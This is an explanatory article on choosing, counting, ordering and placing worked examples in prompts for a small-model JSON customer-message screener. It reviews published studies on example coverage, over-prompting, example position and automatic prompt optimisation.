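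Cover-LS's score fell sharply when the pool contained no combined requests. The helper model had been shown no programs that joined staff and events, so its drafts contained the wrong pieces, and Cover-LS chose examples of those pieces. When the researchers supplied the pieces of the correct program instead, the score rose to 40.7%. Coverage helps only if the list of things to cover is right. The simpler version, which covers the words of the request, needs no draft and scored 35.3%.

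The Cover-LS prompts showed more of the ways in which the parts of the correct program fit together, which helps explain the gains. With eight combined requests in the pool, they contained 86.8% of the program's local structures, against 70.0% for the similar examples. The difference was much smaller for function names and other symbols, at 95.0% and 93.1%.

These results don't apply directly to the shop. Codex was far larger than a small model and had only the examples to learn an unfamiliar notation from, whereas the shop's prompt uses ordinary JSON and describes every field. Cover-LS also chose new examples for each request. But the shop can skip the step that failed, which was guessing what the output would need.

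### A covering set for the screener

Each of the screener's outputs has one of three categories and one of two levels of urgency, plus an order number and a safety concern that can each be filled or null. Three examples are enough to show each of these values at least once. This doesn't count the category "other", which the shop added with its schema and which is discussed below.

| Customer's message | `category` | `urgency` | `order_number` | `safety_concern` |
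|---|---|---|---|---|
| You charged me twice for order 40317. | billing | normal | 40317 | null |
| My parcel should have come on Monday and I fly out tonight. | delivery | high | null | null |
| The plug on the toaster from order 40552 melted. | product | high | 40552 | melted plug |

The set can't be smaller, because each message has only one category. But the only example that mentions a hazard is an urgent product complaint with an order number. A model could infer that it should report a hazard only when the message is urgent, is a product complaint, or includes an order number.

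A slightly different set of three would be worse. Suppose the customer with the late parcel had given an order number and the customer with the toaster had not. The examples would still show every value, but every message with an order number would have a null safety concern. A model that copied this pattern would write null for the kettle from order 41260, even though one of the examples showed a hazard.

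One protection against such accidents is to show every pair of values, for example "delivery" with a hazard or "normal" with a missing order number. Software testers call this pairwise testing. The four fields produce 30 pairs, and each example shows six of them. The three messages in the table show 18 pairs, the most that three examples can. The four-example prompt from the earlier repair shows 21, if the melted plug counts as an urgent product complaint. Adding two messages to that prompt is enough to show all 30.

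| Customer's message | `category` | `urgency` | `order_number` | `safety_concern` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You charged me twice for order 40317. | billing | normal | 40317 | null |
| Do your kettles come in green? | product | normal | null | null |
| Order 40988 should have come on Monday and I fly out tonight. | delivery | high | 40988 | null |
| The plug on the toaster from order 40552 melted. | product | high | 40552 | melted plug |
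| I need a refund today. The heater you sold me started smoking. | billing | high | null | smoking heater |
| Some drain cleaner leaked in last week's parcel. No rush, I've wiped it up. | delivery | normal | null | leaking drain cleaner |

Six examples is the minimum, because each of the three categories has to appear with both levels of urgency. Showing every combination of the four fields would take 24.

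In the larger set, half of the customers report a hazard, compared with 5 in 100 in the shop's hypothetical test set. That could encourage fabrication, much as GPT-3 rarely answered "none" when its examples had equal numbers of every answer. No set of six can avoid this, since each category has to appear once with a hazard and once without. The shop can lower the share of hazards by adding harmless messages, which can also illustrate the new "other" category. A seventh example such as "Are you hiring?" would show that category with normal urgency and two nulls.

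An eighth example could complete the pairs for "other", but it would have to be an urgent message with an order number and a hazard that was not about billing, delivery or a product. Leaving a pair out is better than inventing a message no customer would send. If the shop treats every hazard as urgent, the drain-cleaner message contradicts its rules and should be removed.

The table lists the message about the smoking heater under billing because the customer asks for a refund, but another employee might have chosen product. Writing out the pairs tends to reveal such cases, and the shop should state the rule for them in its instructions instead of leaving the model to infer it from one example.

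This argument rests on reasoning about what a model could infer. No study appears to have compared worked examples that show every value with examples that show every pair, for a model of any size. The closest support is the finding that Codex produced better programs when its prompts contained nearly the same symbols but more combinations of them.

### Coverage methods on small models

More recently, *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (Kweon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested coverage on six small models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, though on labelling tasks and multiple-choice questions instead of structured output. Its method, TopicK, predicts which topics a question involves and which of those the model is weakest on. It then adds examples one at a time, favouring topics that the earlier examples have not covered. For a question about what to call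 animals that eat plants, it picked examples about carnivores, herbivores and omnivores in turn.

TopicK usually beat other methods by a small margin. Averaged over six datasets, its accuracy was 1.59% higher in relative terms than that of the strongest competing methods. The largest gain was on legal questions with Llama-3.2-1B, where accuracy rose from 48.6% to 51.7%. Choosing examples by similarity alone gave 47.0%.

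To isolate the coverage step, Kweon and colleagues also tested the method without tracking the topics it had already covered. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 41.8% to 40.1% on medical questions and from 46.2% to 44.4% on common-sense questions. The effect seems to be real, but it is less than two percentage points. The method also needs a new set of examples for every question.

Xin and colleagues provide the nearest test of a fixed prompt. They sorted the pool into clusters, using the model's own internal representation of each input, and then rewarded sets that revealed many clusters. A plain count would treat a set that has nearly exhausted the pool's variety the same as one that has only begun to explore it. They therefore added an estimate of how many clusters remain unseen, which comes from a formula for estimating the number of undiscovered species from a sample:

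unseen clusters ≈ t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

Here f₁ is the number of clusters that appear once in the set, f₂ the number that appear twice, and so on, while t is the size of the imagined further sample divided by the size of the set. If many clusters appear only once, there are probably many more to find. The method shrinks the later terms to keep the estimate stable.

The addition is simpler for VoteK, which picks one set of examples to use for all queries. It gives a bonus to examples from rare kinds of cluster. The table shows accuracy with ten examples.

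| Model | Dataset | Fixed set | Fixed set with coverage bonus | Diverse set for each query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Banking77 | 51.8% | 54.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CLINC150 | 70.3% | 74.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HWU64 | 60.9% | 67.1% | 79.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Banking77 | 42.1% | 42.6% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | CLINC150 | 59.7% | 59.9% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HWU64 | 45.7% | 49.8% | 56.5% |
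| Gemma-2-9B | Banking77 | 66.5% | 67.7% | 91.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | CLINC150 | 84.9% | 85.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | HWU64 | 79.4% | 79.4% | 90.6% |

The bonus adds about two points on average, but four of the nine comparisons improved by 2.5 points or more and the other five by 1.2 points or less. These tasks have 64 to 150 labels and there was room for only ten examples, so no fixed set could come close to covering all the labels, which limited how much the bonus could help.

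On CLINC150, the bonus filled Qwen2.5-7B's prompt with ten examples that were each alone in their cluster, and accuracy rose by four points. This is mildly reassuring for a shop whose covering set includes unusual examples, such as a leaking bottle of drain cleaner.

Rewarding a set of examples only for the number of clusters it contained did not reliably improve scores. In a test on Llama-3.2-3B, with examples chosen for each query, this version scored 54.3% on HWU64, compared with 56.5% for the same selection method with no coverage reward and 57.1% for the full method. On the other two datasets, the simple count helped slightly. Xin and colleagues note that they have not tested structured outputs.

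### When more labels did not help

An older experiment provides stronger evidence against a simple rule of showing every label. In *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022) drew 100 random sets of four examples for the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 and grouped the results by how many labels each set contained. On TREC, a collection of questions sorted into six labels by the kind of answer they need, accuracy was highest when the examples showed exactly two labels and fell as they showed more.

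The pattern did not hold on AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics. Example sets that covered all four labels had the highest accuracy, with little variation between sets, but sets with three labels did no better than sets with two. Balancing the labels was no more dependable than covering them all. On Amazon reviews, four positive examples averaged 87.8% accuracy, while two positive and two negative examples averaged 83.3%.

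That last result seems to contradict Liu's finding that base models almost always fail when every example has the same label. The scoring may explain some of the difference. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues calibrated the model by measuring its preference among the labels on an input with no content and correcting for it. If they did so here, the correction would have offset much of the bias from four positive labels. This correction isn't applied to a screener that writes its answers as text.

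GPT-2 is also a poor guide to current small models. It was not trained to follow instructions, and it did worse than chance with some sets of examples. On TREC, its accuracy with the worst of 30 sets was 10.0%, while guessing would give 16.7%. The reason two labels worked best for GPT-2 may have little relevance to an instruction-tuned model.

*Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on the same two datasets, always with one random example of each label. Accuracy rose from 70.5% without examples to 73.8% on TREC, and from 72.9% to 84.1% on AG News. Covering every label therefore didn't lower accuracy on TREC, but the experiment never left any labels out, so it can't show whether covering two labels would have been better than covering all six. Even with every label present, whether the model answered a given question correctly could depend on which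 examples it saw.

The most direct recent comparison of partial and full coverage was too small to be conclusive. In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, Bezerra and Amancio (2026) asked models why one scientific paper cites another. Like the shop, they put the same examples before every query. One dataset has six possible reasons for a citation. The prompt with three examples covered only three of these reasons and left out "background", the most common, while the prompt with six examples covered them all.

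The metric was macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. gpt-oss-20b scored 0.585 with three examples and 0.600 with six. The test had only 92 items, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.110 lower with three examples to 0.062 higher. Missing labels may therefore lower the score substantially or not at all.

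The comparison has other weaknesses. Going from three examples to six changes both their number and their coverage, and the model is larger than the small models discussed here. More importantly, the instructions already gave a definition and a sample sentence for every label, so the model had information about all of them even without worked examples. This may be why it scored 0.617 with none.

Those definitions had a clearer effect than the examples did. On a second dataset, with three labels and one example of each, Bezerra and Amancio compared a prompt that defined the labels with one that only listed them. The definitions raised gpt-oss-20b's score from 0.663 to 0.758 and Phi-4-reasoning's from 0.629 to 0.657, and both differences were statistically significant. A developer who has no room to show a rare category can still define it and quote a typical message in a line or two of the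 instructions.

### Why fields may need coverage more than labels

Evidence suggests that leaving some labels out of the examples often does little damage, but assuming the same about fields would be risky. The argument that follows is an inference, because no published experiment has varied the coverage of both fields and labels in the same prompt.

A label's absence from the examples is only weak evidence that the label is forbidden. Each example can show only one label, so a short prompt often omits some. If six labels are equally common, the chance that a particular one doesn't appear in four random examples is (5/6)⁴, or about 48%.

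An output object shows all its fields at once. Suppose a field belongs in every output, but a careless developer forgets it in one example out of 20. The chance that all four examples in a prompt omit it is then 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. Four examples without the field are therefore very strong evidence that the output should not contain it. If the developer did forget it in all four, even a model that reasoned perfectly would wrongly conclude that the field should be left out.

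This calculation applies only to fields that should always appear. If the schema allows `safety_concern` to be omitted when there is no hazard, and 5% of customers report a hazard, the chance that four random messages all lack the field is 0.95⁴, or 81%. In that case, four examples without the field would mislead only a model that copies the structure of its examples.

The measured gains are consistent with this. Coverage added 23 points in one test on programs, but usually only a few on labels and multiple-choice questions. That gap isn't a fair measure of how much the type of output matters, because the test on programs also used a much larger model, more examples and a notation that the model had to learn from the prompt. Wang and Jia likewise suggest that their own method, matching labels, may be less suitable for structured outputs, where an example's usefulness may depend on coverage.

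Enforcing the schema weakens the argument considerably, because the examples then influence only whether the model writes null or a description of the hazard, which is much more like choosing a label. A shop that enforces its schema should worry less about showing every field and more about showing each important field filled in some examples and null in others. A shop that can't enforce it needs examples that do both.

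### Letting a test decide

No rule in these studies reliably predicts which set of examples will work best, so it makes sense to write several sets and compare them. Zhang and colleagues tried the simplest version of this on GPT-2, drawing ten random sets of four examples, scoring each on 100 labelled inputs and keeping the best. Average accuracy over four tasks was 72.5%, compared with 59.6% for a single random set. Building a set one example at a time, always adding whichever raised the score most, gave 78.0% but took many more runs.

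A fixed prompt suits this approach well because the shop has to do the work only once. It could compare the three-example set, the six-example set and a few variants with different messages on recall for `safety_concern` and the rate of invented hazards.

An ordinary sample of messages has too few hazards to compare sets of examples. If only five in 100 messages report hazards, missing one changes recall by 20 points, and the best set might have scored highest by luck. The shop could collect or write 100 messages that report hazards and 100 that don't, and keep them separate from the messages in the prompt. The best set's score will usually be somewhat too high, so the shop should also test that set on messages that weren't used to choose it.

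## How the number, order and position of examples change the result

Once the shop has chosen its messages, it still has to arrange them. The prompt could show two examples or all six, which can be ordered in 720 ways, and the examples could go above or below the rules. Few experiments change only one of these things at a time, so it can be hard to tell which one caused a difference in the results.

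### From no examples to eight

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, tested five models on 200 AG News articles, with zero to eight examples in the prompt. The instruction listed the four topics and told the model to reply with only the topic's name. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
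| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in the table known to be small. Two examples raised its score by 34 points, but with eight the score fell almost back to its level with none. The choice of test articles can't explain changes this large, since the 95% confidence interval is 0.46 to 0.59 with no examples, 0.82 to 0.91 with two and 0.49 to 0.62 with eight. Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini gained 4 and 5 points, which could be chance. The other two models did best with no examples.

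Those intervals don't account for the choice of examples. Dwivedi and Soni used one set for each number, in one order, so the columns differ in which examples they use as well as how many. A prompt with fewer than four examples can't cover four topics. They also grouped the examples by topic, which may have lowered some scores. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models did better when the labels were scattered through the prompt.

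Llama 3.1 8B did well with one example and badly with eight, so missing topics can't be its main problem. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that eight examples were more text than it could handle. That is hard to believe, because eight short news items come to several hundred tokens, and Tang and colleagues got their best results from the same model with 10 to 20 examples on a different sorting task.

The experiment also had a problem reading the answers. The first version of the scoring program rejected many replies from Llama 3.3 70B, including 76% of its replies to prompts with five examples, which gave the model a score of 0.256. A corrected version rejected only 2% and raised the score to 0.785. But the published explanation doesn't fit the published code. The sample of a rejected reply is a long sentence ending in "World", yet the original program, as printed, accepts any reply that contains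 a topic's name. The sentence also exceeds the experiment's 20-token limit. The cause of the rejections is therefore unclear, which makes the corrected scores for this model less trustworthy too.

Dwivedi and Soni don't report how many replies from Llama 3.1 8B were unreadable. The model's low scores may come from wrong topics or from replies that hadn't reached a topic by the twentieth token.

The experiment shows that one example can fix a small model's poor performance under a strict output format. Since that example showed only one of the four topics, it probably helped by showing what an answer looks like, much as in Min and colleagues' experiments. The best number of examples also differs between models, so the number recommended in one model's guide is unreliable for another. The experiment does not establish that eight examples are too many for Llama 3.1 8B, because a different eight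 might have worked well.

The shop could test the effect of the number of examples more fairly by holding coverage constant. It would write four sets of six messages, with every pair of values appearing in each set, and compare prompts that contain one, two and four sets. The share of hazards would then stay the same as the prompt grew. Testing each prompt with its examples shuffled several ways would show how much of any difference comes from order.

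### Examples alongside detailed instructions

The right number of examples may also depend on the instructions above them. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) studied a task much closer to the shop's. Models read messages between patients and clinicians and returned JSON that assigned each passage one of 9 codes, such as giving information or sharing a decision, and one of 38 more specific sub-codes. The JSON also quoted the words that justified them.

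The researchers compared a plain instruction with a dense one. The dense version used tagged sections and added reasoning steps, rules for easily confused labels, information on who wrote the message, a strict output schema and a final checklist. The table gives the F1 score for the codes, out of 100.

| Model | Plain, no examples | Plain, 1 example | Dense, no examples | Dense, 1 example | Dense, 2 examples |
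|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.6 | 25.0 | 24.7 | 31.0 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.4 | 39.8 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 64.5 | 64.6 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 71.0 |

The table leaves out the plain instruction with two examples because its published scores are identical to those for the plain instruction with no examples, almost certainly because of a copying error.

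Without examples, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 3 points lower with the dense instruction than with the plain one. With one example, it scored 6 points higher with the dense instruction than with the plain one, and a second example added another 4. Fodeh and colleagues think the examples helped the smallest model interpret the denser template. That is plausible, though the initial loss is small and occurred in only one of the four models. The improvement came mostly from fewer wrong codes. With two examples instead of none, precision rose from 20.8% to 35.9%, while recall rose only from 30.2% to 34.8%.

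With the plain instruction and no examples, Llama-3.1-8B got no codes right, although it quoted some of the right passages. Adding either one example or the dense instruction brought the score to just over 50, and using both added only a few more points.

Adding examples can also lower a score. With the dense instruction, Llama-3.1-8B's score for quoting the right words fell from 65.7 to 59.0 with one example and stayed there with two. Its recall rose slightly, but its precision fell from 59% to 48% because it quoted more text that the annotators had not marked. A shop that checked only `category` could miss a similar loss in `safety_concern`.

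### Too many examples

Tang and colleagues use the term "over-prompting" for adding examples until performance drops. They gave seven models between 0 and 160 examples and asked them to sort software requirements into functional (what a program must do) and non-functional (such as how fast or secure it must be).

| Model | Effect of adding examples, on the larger dataset |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Decline from the start |
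| Gemma-3-4B | Peak at roughly 5 to 20, then a slow decline |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Peak at roughly 5 to 20, then a slow decline |
| Mistral-7B | Continued improvement |
| GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo | Peak at roughly 5 to 20, then a slow decline |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Improvement, then a plateau |

With more than 20 examples, Llama-3.2-3B either labeled every requirement functional or appeared to choose labels at random. With a dozen categories instead of two, it tended to assign several categories to a single requirement, and its performance became much worse beyond 80 examples. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B also declined steeply on the dozen-category task.

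Tang and colleagues suggest that models may need about 8 billion parameters to use many examples well. Mistral-7B is an obvious exception, and the declines in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o don't fit the idea very well either.

These curves may exaggerate the harm caused by the number of examples alone. For each requirement, the software picked the examples with the most similar wording, so longer prompts also included less relevant ones. A fixed prompt doesn't have this problem, because its examples are no more relevant to a given customer when there are six than when there are 60.

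Models also seem to need fewer examples when the categories match what they learned in training. After the researchers relabelled one dataset to follow a newer industry standard and merged some narrow categories, every model reached its best score with fewer examples.

*Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found a similar limit on algebra, where Gemini 2.0's performance levelled off at about 10 examples and usually declined beyond 50.

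The length of the examples may matter more than their number. In one comparison from *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with much longer worked solutions to related problems cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer of the long solutions, so that the prompt was no longer than it had been with the random examples, brought accuracy back to about 68%. The shop's examples take perhaps 50 tokens each, so six of them together are shorter than one worked solution to a hard maths problem. An extraction prompt that uses whole documents as examples would reach a harmful length with far fewer of them.

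### Models that reason before they answer

Examples often worsen the performance of models, including small ones, that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models of up to 32 billion parameters on competition maths and graduate-level science questions. For each question, they retrieved similar problems and high-quality solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

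Every model did worse with the solutions in its prompt, and accuracy fell further with each one added. On the maths questions, one solution lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. The losses on the science questions were smaller, at 4 to 8 points with three solutions.

Wang and colleagues identify two causes. A model may treat a problem that resembles the example as the same problem and copy the example's steps. In one case, the example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of about 18, and the model applied the same split to a divisibility question that needed a different method. A model may also fail to apply a method from the example that would have helped. The researchers tried letting the model reason with the example in view, then removing the example before the model wrote its answer. This worked better than an ordinary prompt with one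 example, but not as well as a prompt with no examples.

Two other papers report similar results. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that examples with worked reasoning mainly helped strong models match the expected output format, and that prompts without them usually scored as well or better. In *Absurd World* (2026), examples consistently lowered scores on logic puzzles with altered rules, and its authors could not explain why.

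None of this is direct evidence about a screener, whose examples each pair a short message with a JSON object and contain no reasoning to copy. But it weakens the case for examples when a model reasons before answering and software enforces the schema, because the software then guarantees the format without them. A shop with such a model should also test a prompt with no examples.

### Before or after the question

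Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, studied position by moving one unchanged block of five examples around the prompt. They tested ten open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks, with 200 questions per task, and used two measures:

accuracy change = accuracy with examples in that position − accuracy with no examples

prediction change = answers that differ from those in the default position / all answers

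The default position for the examples is the start of the user's message. Prediction change is the share of answers that change when the examples move from there, and it can reveal differences that accuracy doesn't show. If moving the examples corrects ten answers out of 200 and makes ten correct answers wrong, accuracy stays the same but the prediction change is 10%. Two prompts with equal accuracy could therefore give wrong answers to different customers of the shop.

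Averaging the published scores of the ten models gives the following accuracies on news topics (AG News), school science questions (ARC) and exam questions from many subjects (MMLU).

| Position of the examples | AG News | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of system prompt | 80.4% | 79.5% | 68.9% |
| End of system prompt | 80.5% | 81.0% | 69.5% |
| Start of user message | 79.6% | 79.7% | 68.7% |
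| End of user message, after the question | 77.3% | 74.0% | 45.2% |

Cobbina and Zhou recommend placing examples early and report gains of up to 6 points from putting them at the start of the prompt. The averages support a simpler rule of putting the examples anywhere before the question. On MMLU, the three positions before the question did not differ significantly, but all three were significantly better than the position after it.

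The swings were largest in small models. On AG News, Qwen 1.5B scored 76% with the examples at the start of the system prompt, 69% in the default position and 56% with them after the question. Moving them from the default position to the end changed nearly half of its answers. On MMLU, putting the examples last lowered Llama 3 3B's score from 57% to 23% and Cohere 8B's from 93% to 5%. The 93% is suspicious because Qwen 72B never scored above 83%. Size alone didn't determine how much the scores changed, since Llama 3 8B scored between 57% and 59% on MMLU in every position.

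It is less clear how much the examples helped compared with using none. In the significance tests, average accuracy on MMLU without examples is 34%, about half the score with examples before the question. But the paper also counts how many answers became right or wrong with the examples in each position. Those counts include changes for the default position, so they must be relative to a prompt with no examples, and they imply an accuracy without examples of about 68%. If that is right, the five examples barely helped on average. For Qwen 1.5B on AG News, the same calculation gives 76.5% without examples, so the examples lowered its accuracy in every position, by an amount that depended on the position.

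The main exceptions were school maths problems. Llama 3 70B scored 6 out of 100 with the examples at the start of the system prompt and 42 with them after the question. Qwen 7B scored 25 with the examples at the start of the system prompt and 44 with them at the end. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so these differences may partly reflect how much the models wrote.

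For a screener, the safest place for examples looks like the end of the system prompt, after the rules and before the customer's message. OpenAI's prompt-engineering guide uses the same order. Cobbina and Zhou did not test the other arrangement that providers suggest, in which examples are written as earlier turns of the conversation.

### The order of the examples

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) found that reordering the same examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu et al., 2022) found that some orders came close to the best published results while others did little better than guessing.

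Newer models give steadier results. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of order with the effect of choosing different examples. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples and ran each set in the same ten orders, which gave 100 scores. The spread of scores within a set measures sensitivity to order, and the spread across sets in a fixed order measures sensitivity to the choice of examples.

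Across models that mostly had between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters, the average standard deviation was 2.0 points when the order of examples changed and 2.3 when the choice of examples changed. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of ten orders would typically be about 6 points apart. Within a model family, smaller models were usually a little more sensitive. Qwen2.5's standard deviation for order fell from 2.2 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.2 at 7 billion, but Llama 3's rose from 1.8 at 1 billion to 2.8 at 8 billion.

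When Li and colleagues reordered eight examples for AG News, scores varied with an average standard deviation of 2.7 points. In Dwivedi and Soni's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B dropped 31 points when the number of examples rose from two to eight, which is probably too much for order alone to explain. The comparison isn't exact, because Li and colleagues used random orders and Dwivedi and Soni grouped the examples by topic.

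No ordering rule worked everywhere, but testing could find a good order. Li and colleagues scored random orders on a set of labelled questions, then tried the best one on new questions. On classification tasks, testing 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach 98% of the accuracy of the best order in hindsight, and about 250 labelled questions were enough to choose between them. The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because if accuracy averages 80% across orders with a standard deviation of 2 points, an order picked at random already reaches about 94% of the accuracy of the best of 128.

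A good order is also specific to its task. When Li and colleagues took the best order for one set of maths problems and used it on another, it did no better than an average order. The shop would therefore have to repeat the search whenever it changed its examples. It can easily shuffle the examples so that neither the categories nor the hazards are bunched together, and trying a few such shuffles on the test messages will show whether a longer search is worthwhile.

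### Wording, layout and the scoring method

Early research on wording and layout also found large effects. According to *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026), Sclar and colleagues (2024) showed that formatting alone could change accuracy substantially, and argued that researchers should report results for several formats instead of one. In another case, changing the labels on multiple-choice options from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

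Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) described that reversal in *Flaw or Artifact?* and suspected that the scoring was partly responsible. They wrote 12 versions of each prompt, with different wording and answer formats, and ran them on seven models, four of which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. They scored the results with the usual automatic methods, which compare the probabilities of the answer options or search the reply for an exact match. They also had another language model judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

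On the school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under the automatic method ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the language model judged the answers, Gemma's accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2-7B all had standard deviations of about one point or less under the judge. Most of the apparent sensitivity to the prompt came from correct answers that the automatic method failed to recognise.

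A lenient judge could produce the same pattern by accepting almost anything, so Hua and colleagues had people check 600 answers for each dataset, and these people's verdicts closely matched the judge's. On maths problems, an automatic scorer that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge, so a language model isn't essential for reliable scoring.

Even when average scores are stable, some individual answers change between right and wrong. Across all the datasets, human checkers gave 73% of questions the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 prompts. Answers to the other 27% were right under some wordings and wrong under others. On the hardest science questions, only 52% got the same verdict under every prompt.

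Hua and colleagues changed the wording of prompts, not the order or number of examples. Their result is a reason to check whether the effects of order and number also come from scoring, but it doesn't prove that they do. Li and colleagues scored written answers by exact match or numerical closeness, and Cobbina and Zhou used a program to extract each answer from the reply, so both could have counted some correct answers as wrong.

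An answer that the shop's software can't read is a real failure, however a judge would score it, but the remedy depends on the kind of failure. If one arrangement of examples produces more unreadable replies, stripping code fences or enforcing the schema may remove the difference, and the examples can stay as they are. If the replies are readable but `safety_concern` is wrongly null, the shop has to change the prompt. When the shop compares arrangements, it should therefore count wrong values only after its software has repaired what it can.

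## How hand-written prompts compare with optimised prompts and training

So far the shop has written every part of its prompt by hand. It could instead train the small model on labelled messages, alter the model's activations while it runs, or have a larger model rewrite the prompt. Each takes more work to set up than a handful of worked examples, so the question is how much more accurate it makes the same small model.

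### An untested draft against an optimiser

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to answer maths problems in JSON, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. They scored output accuracy, so a right answer in unreadable JSON counted as a failure. The table shows the results of five strategies on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K.

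| Strategy | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand-written prompt | 44.4% | 0% | 74.3% |
| Constrained decoding, no system prompt | 52.5% | 15.3% | 32.8% |
| Constrained decoding with a hand-written prompt | 19.6% | 22.9% | 46.9% |
| Optimised prompt (average of five runs) | 84.2% | 87.4% | 85.8% |

The zeros in the first row are expected, since nobody had asked the models for JSON. The models still solved 77% to 85% of the problems. On MATH, a harder set, the hand-written prompt scored 8.5%, 0% and 0%, while the optimised prompts averaged 40.0%, 40.2% and 34.3%.

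The optimiser, AloLab, starts from the hand-written prompt and works in rounds:

1. The small model answers 150 training problems and 100 validation problems with the current prompt.
2. A program checks whether each reply is valid JSON and whether the answer is right.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, reads the replies and their scores and lists the recurring failures and successes.
4. A second call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrites the prompt to fix the failures and keep what works. This call also receives the history of earlier attempts.
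5. After four rounds and three rewrites, the software keeps the prompt with the highest output accuracy on the validation problems.

Over five runs on GSM8K, each run took an average of about 1,000 calls to the small model and 6 to Claude. MATH needed twice as many calls to the small model because its training and validation sets were larger. Galeone and colleagues point out that the method needs no labelled demonstrations. But it does need the right answer to every problem it checks, which for the shop would mean labelling about 250 messages.

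Results depended heavily on the quality of the optimising model. When Galeone and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the weaker Claude 3 Haiku, Llama's average score on GSM8K fell from 84.2% to 61.0%. Three of the five runs with Haiku ended below 50%, while the other two produced prompts about as good as Sonnet's. A developer with only a weak optimiser could therefore probably get a good prompt by running it several times and keeping the prompt that scores best on validation problems.

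### How much of the gap was formatting

Gemma scored 0% with the hand-written prompt because it put code fences around every JSON object and the parser rejected them all, so the score is almost no evidence of its maths ability. Galeone and colleagues also scored the replies with a tolerant parser that recovers the answer from badly formatted output. They report that score for four of the cases in which the hand-written prompt got 0%, including one with the larger model GPT-4o.

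| Model and problems | Hand-written prompt, strict parser | Hand-written prompt, tolerant parser | Optimised prompt, strict parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 0% | 88.4% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 0% | 95.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 0% | 32.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 0% | 47.5% | 34.3% |

In the first two rows, one line of code that strips the fences would recover nearly all of the optimiser's gain. In the last row, the tolerant parser does better than the optimised prompts, two of which led Qwen to write its answers in a notation the strict parser couldn't read. Only Gemma's result on MATH shows a gain that better parsing would not have produced. Llama gained 40 points on GSM8K and Qwen gained 11, but there are no tolerant-parser scores for their hand-written prompts, so it is unclear how much of each gain came from format and how much from content.

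The optimiser changed more than fences. The hand-written prompt for MATH suggested LaTeX, a formula notation full of backslashes, and a stray backslash makes a JSON string invalid. The optimiser replaced this suggestion with an instruction to write fractions as "3/4". In the run that Galeone and colleagues describe, valid JSON rose from 47.4% to 77.9% of outputs, and output accuracy from 8.5% to 39.0%.

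A developer who read ten of Llama's failed replies could have made this change, although the paper argues that no amount of refining a static prompt could have achieved it. The paper defines a hand-written prompt as one that somebody writes before running the model, so the experiment compares an untested draft with a tested prompt. The ablation also suggests that reading the failures matters most, since hiding the small model's name, size and family from the optimiser lowered average accuracy by only 0.7 points.

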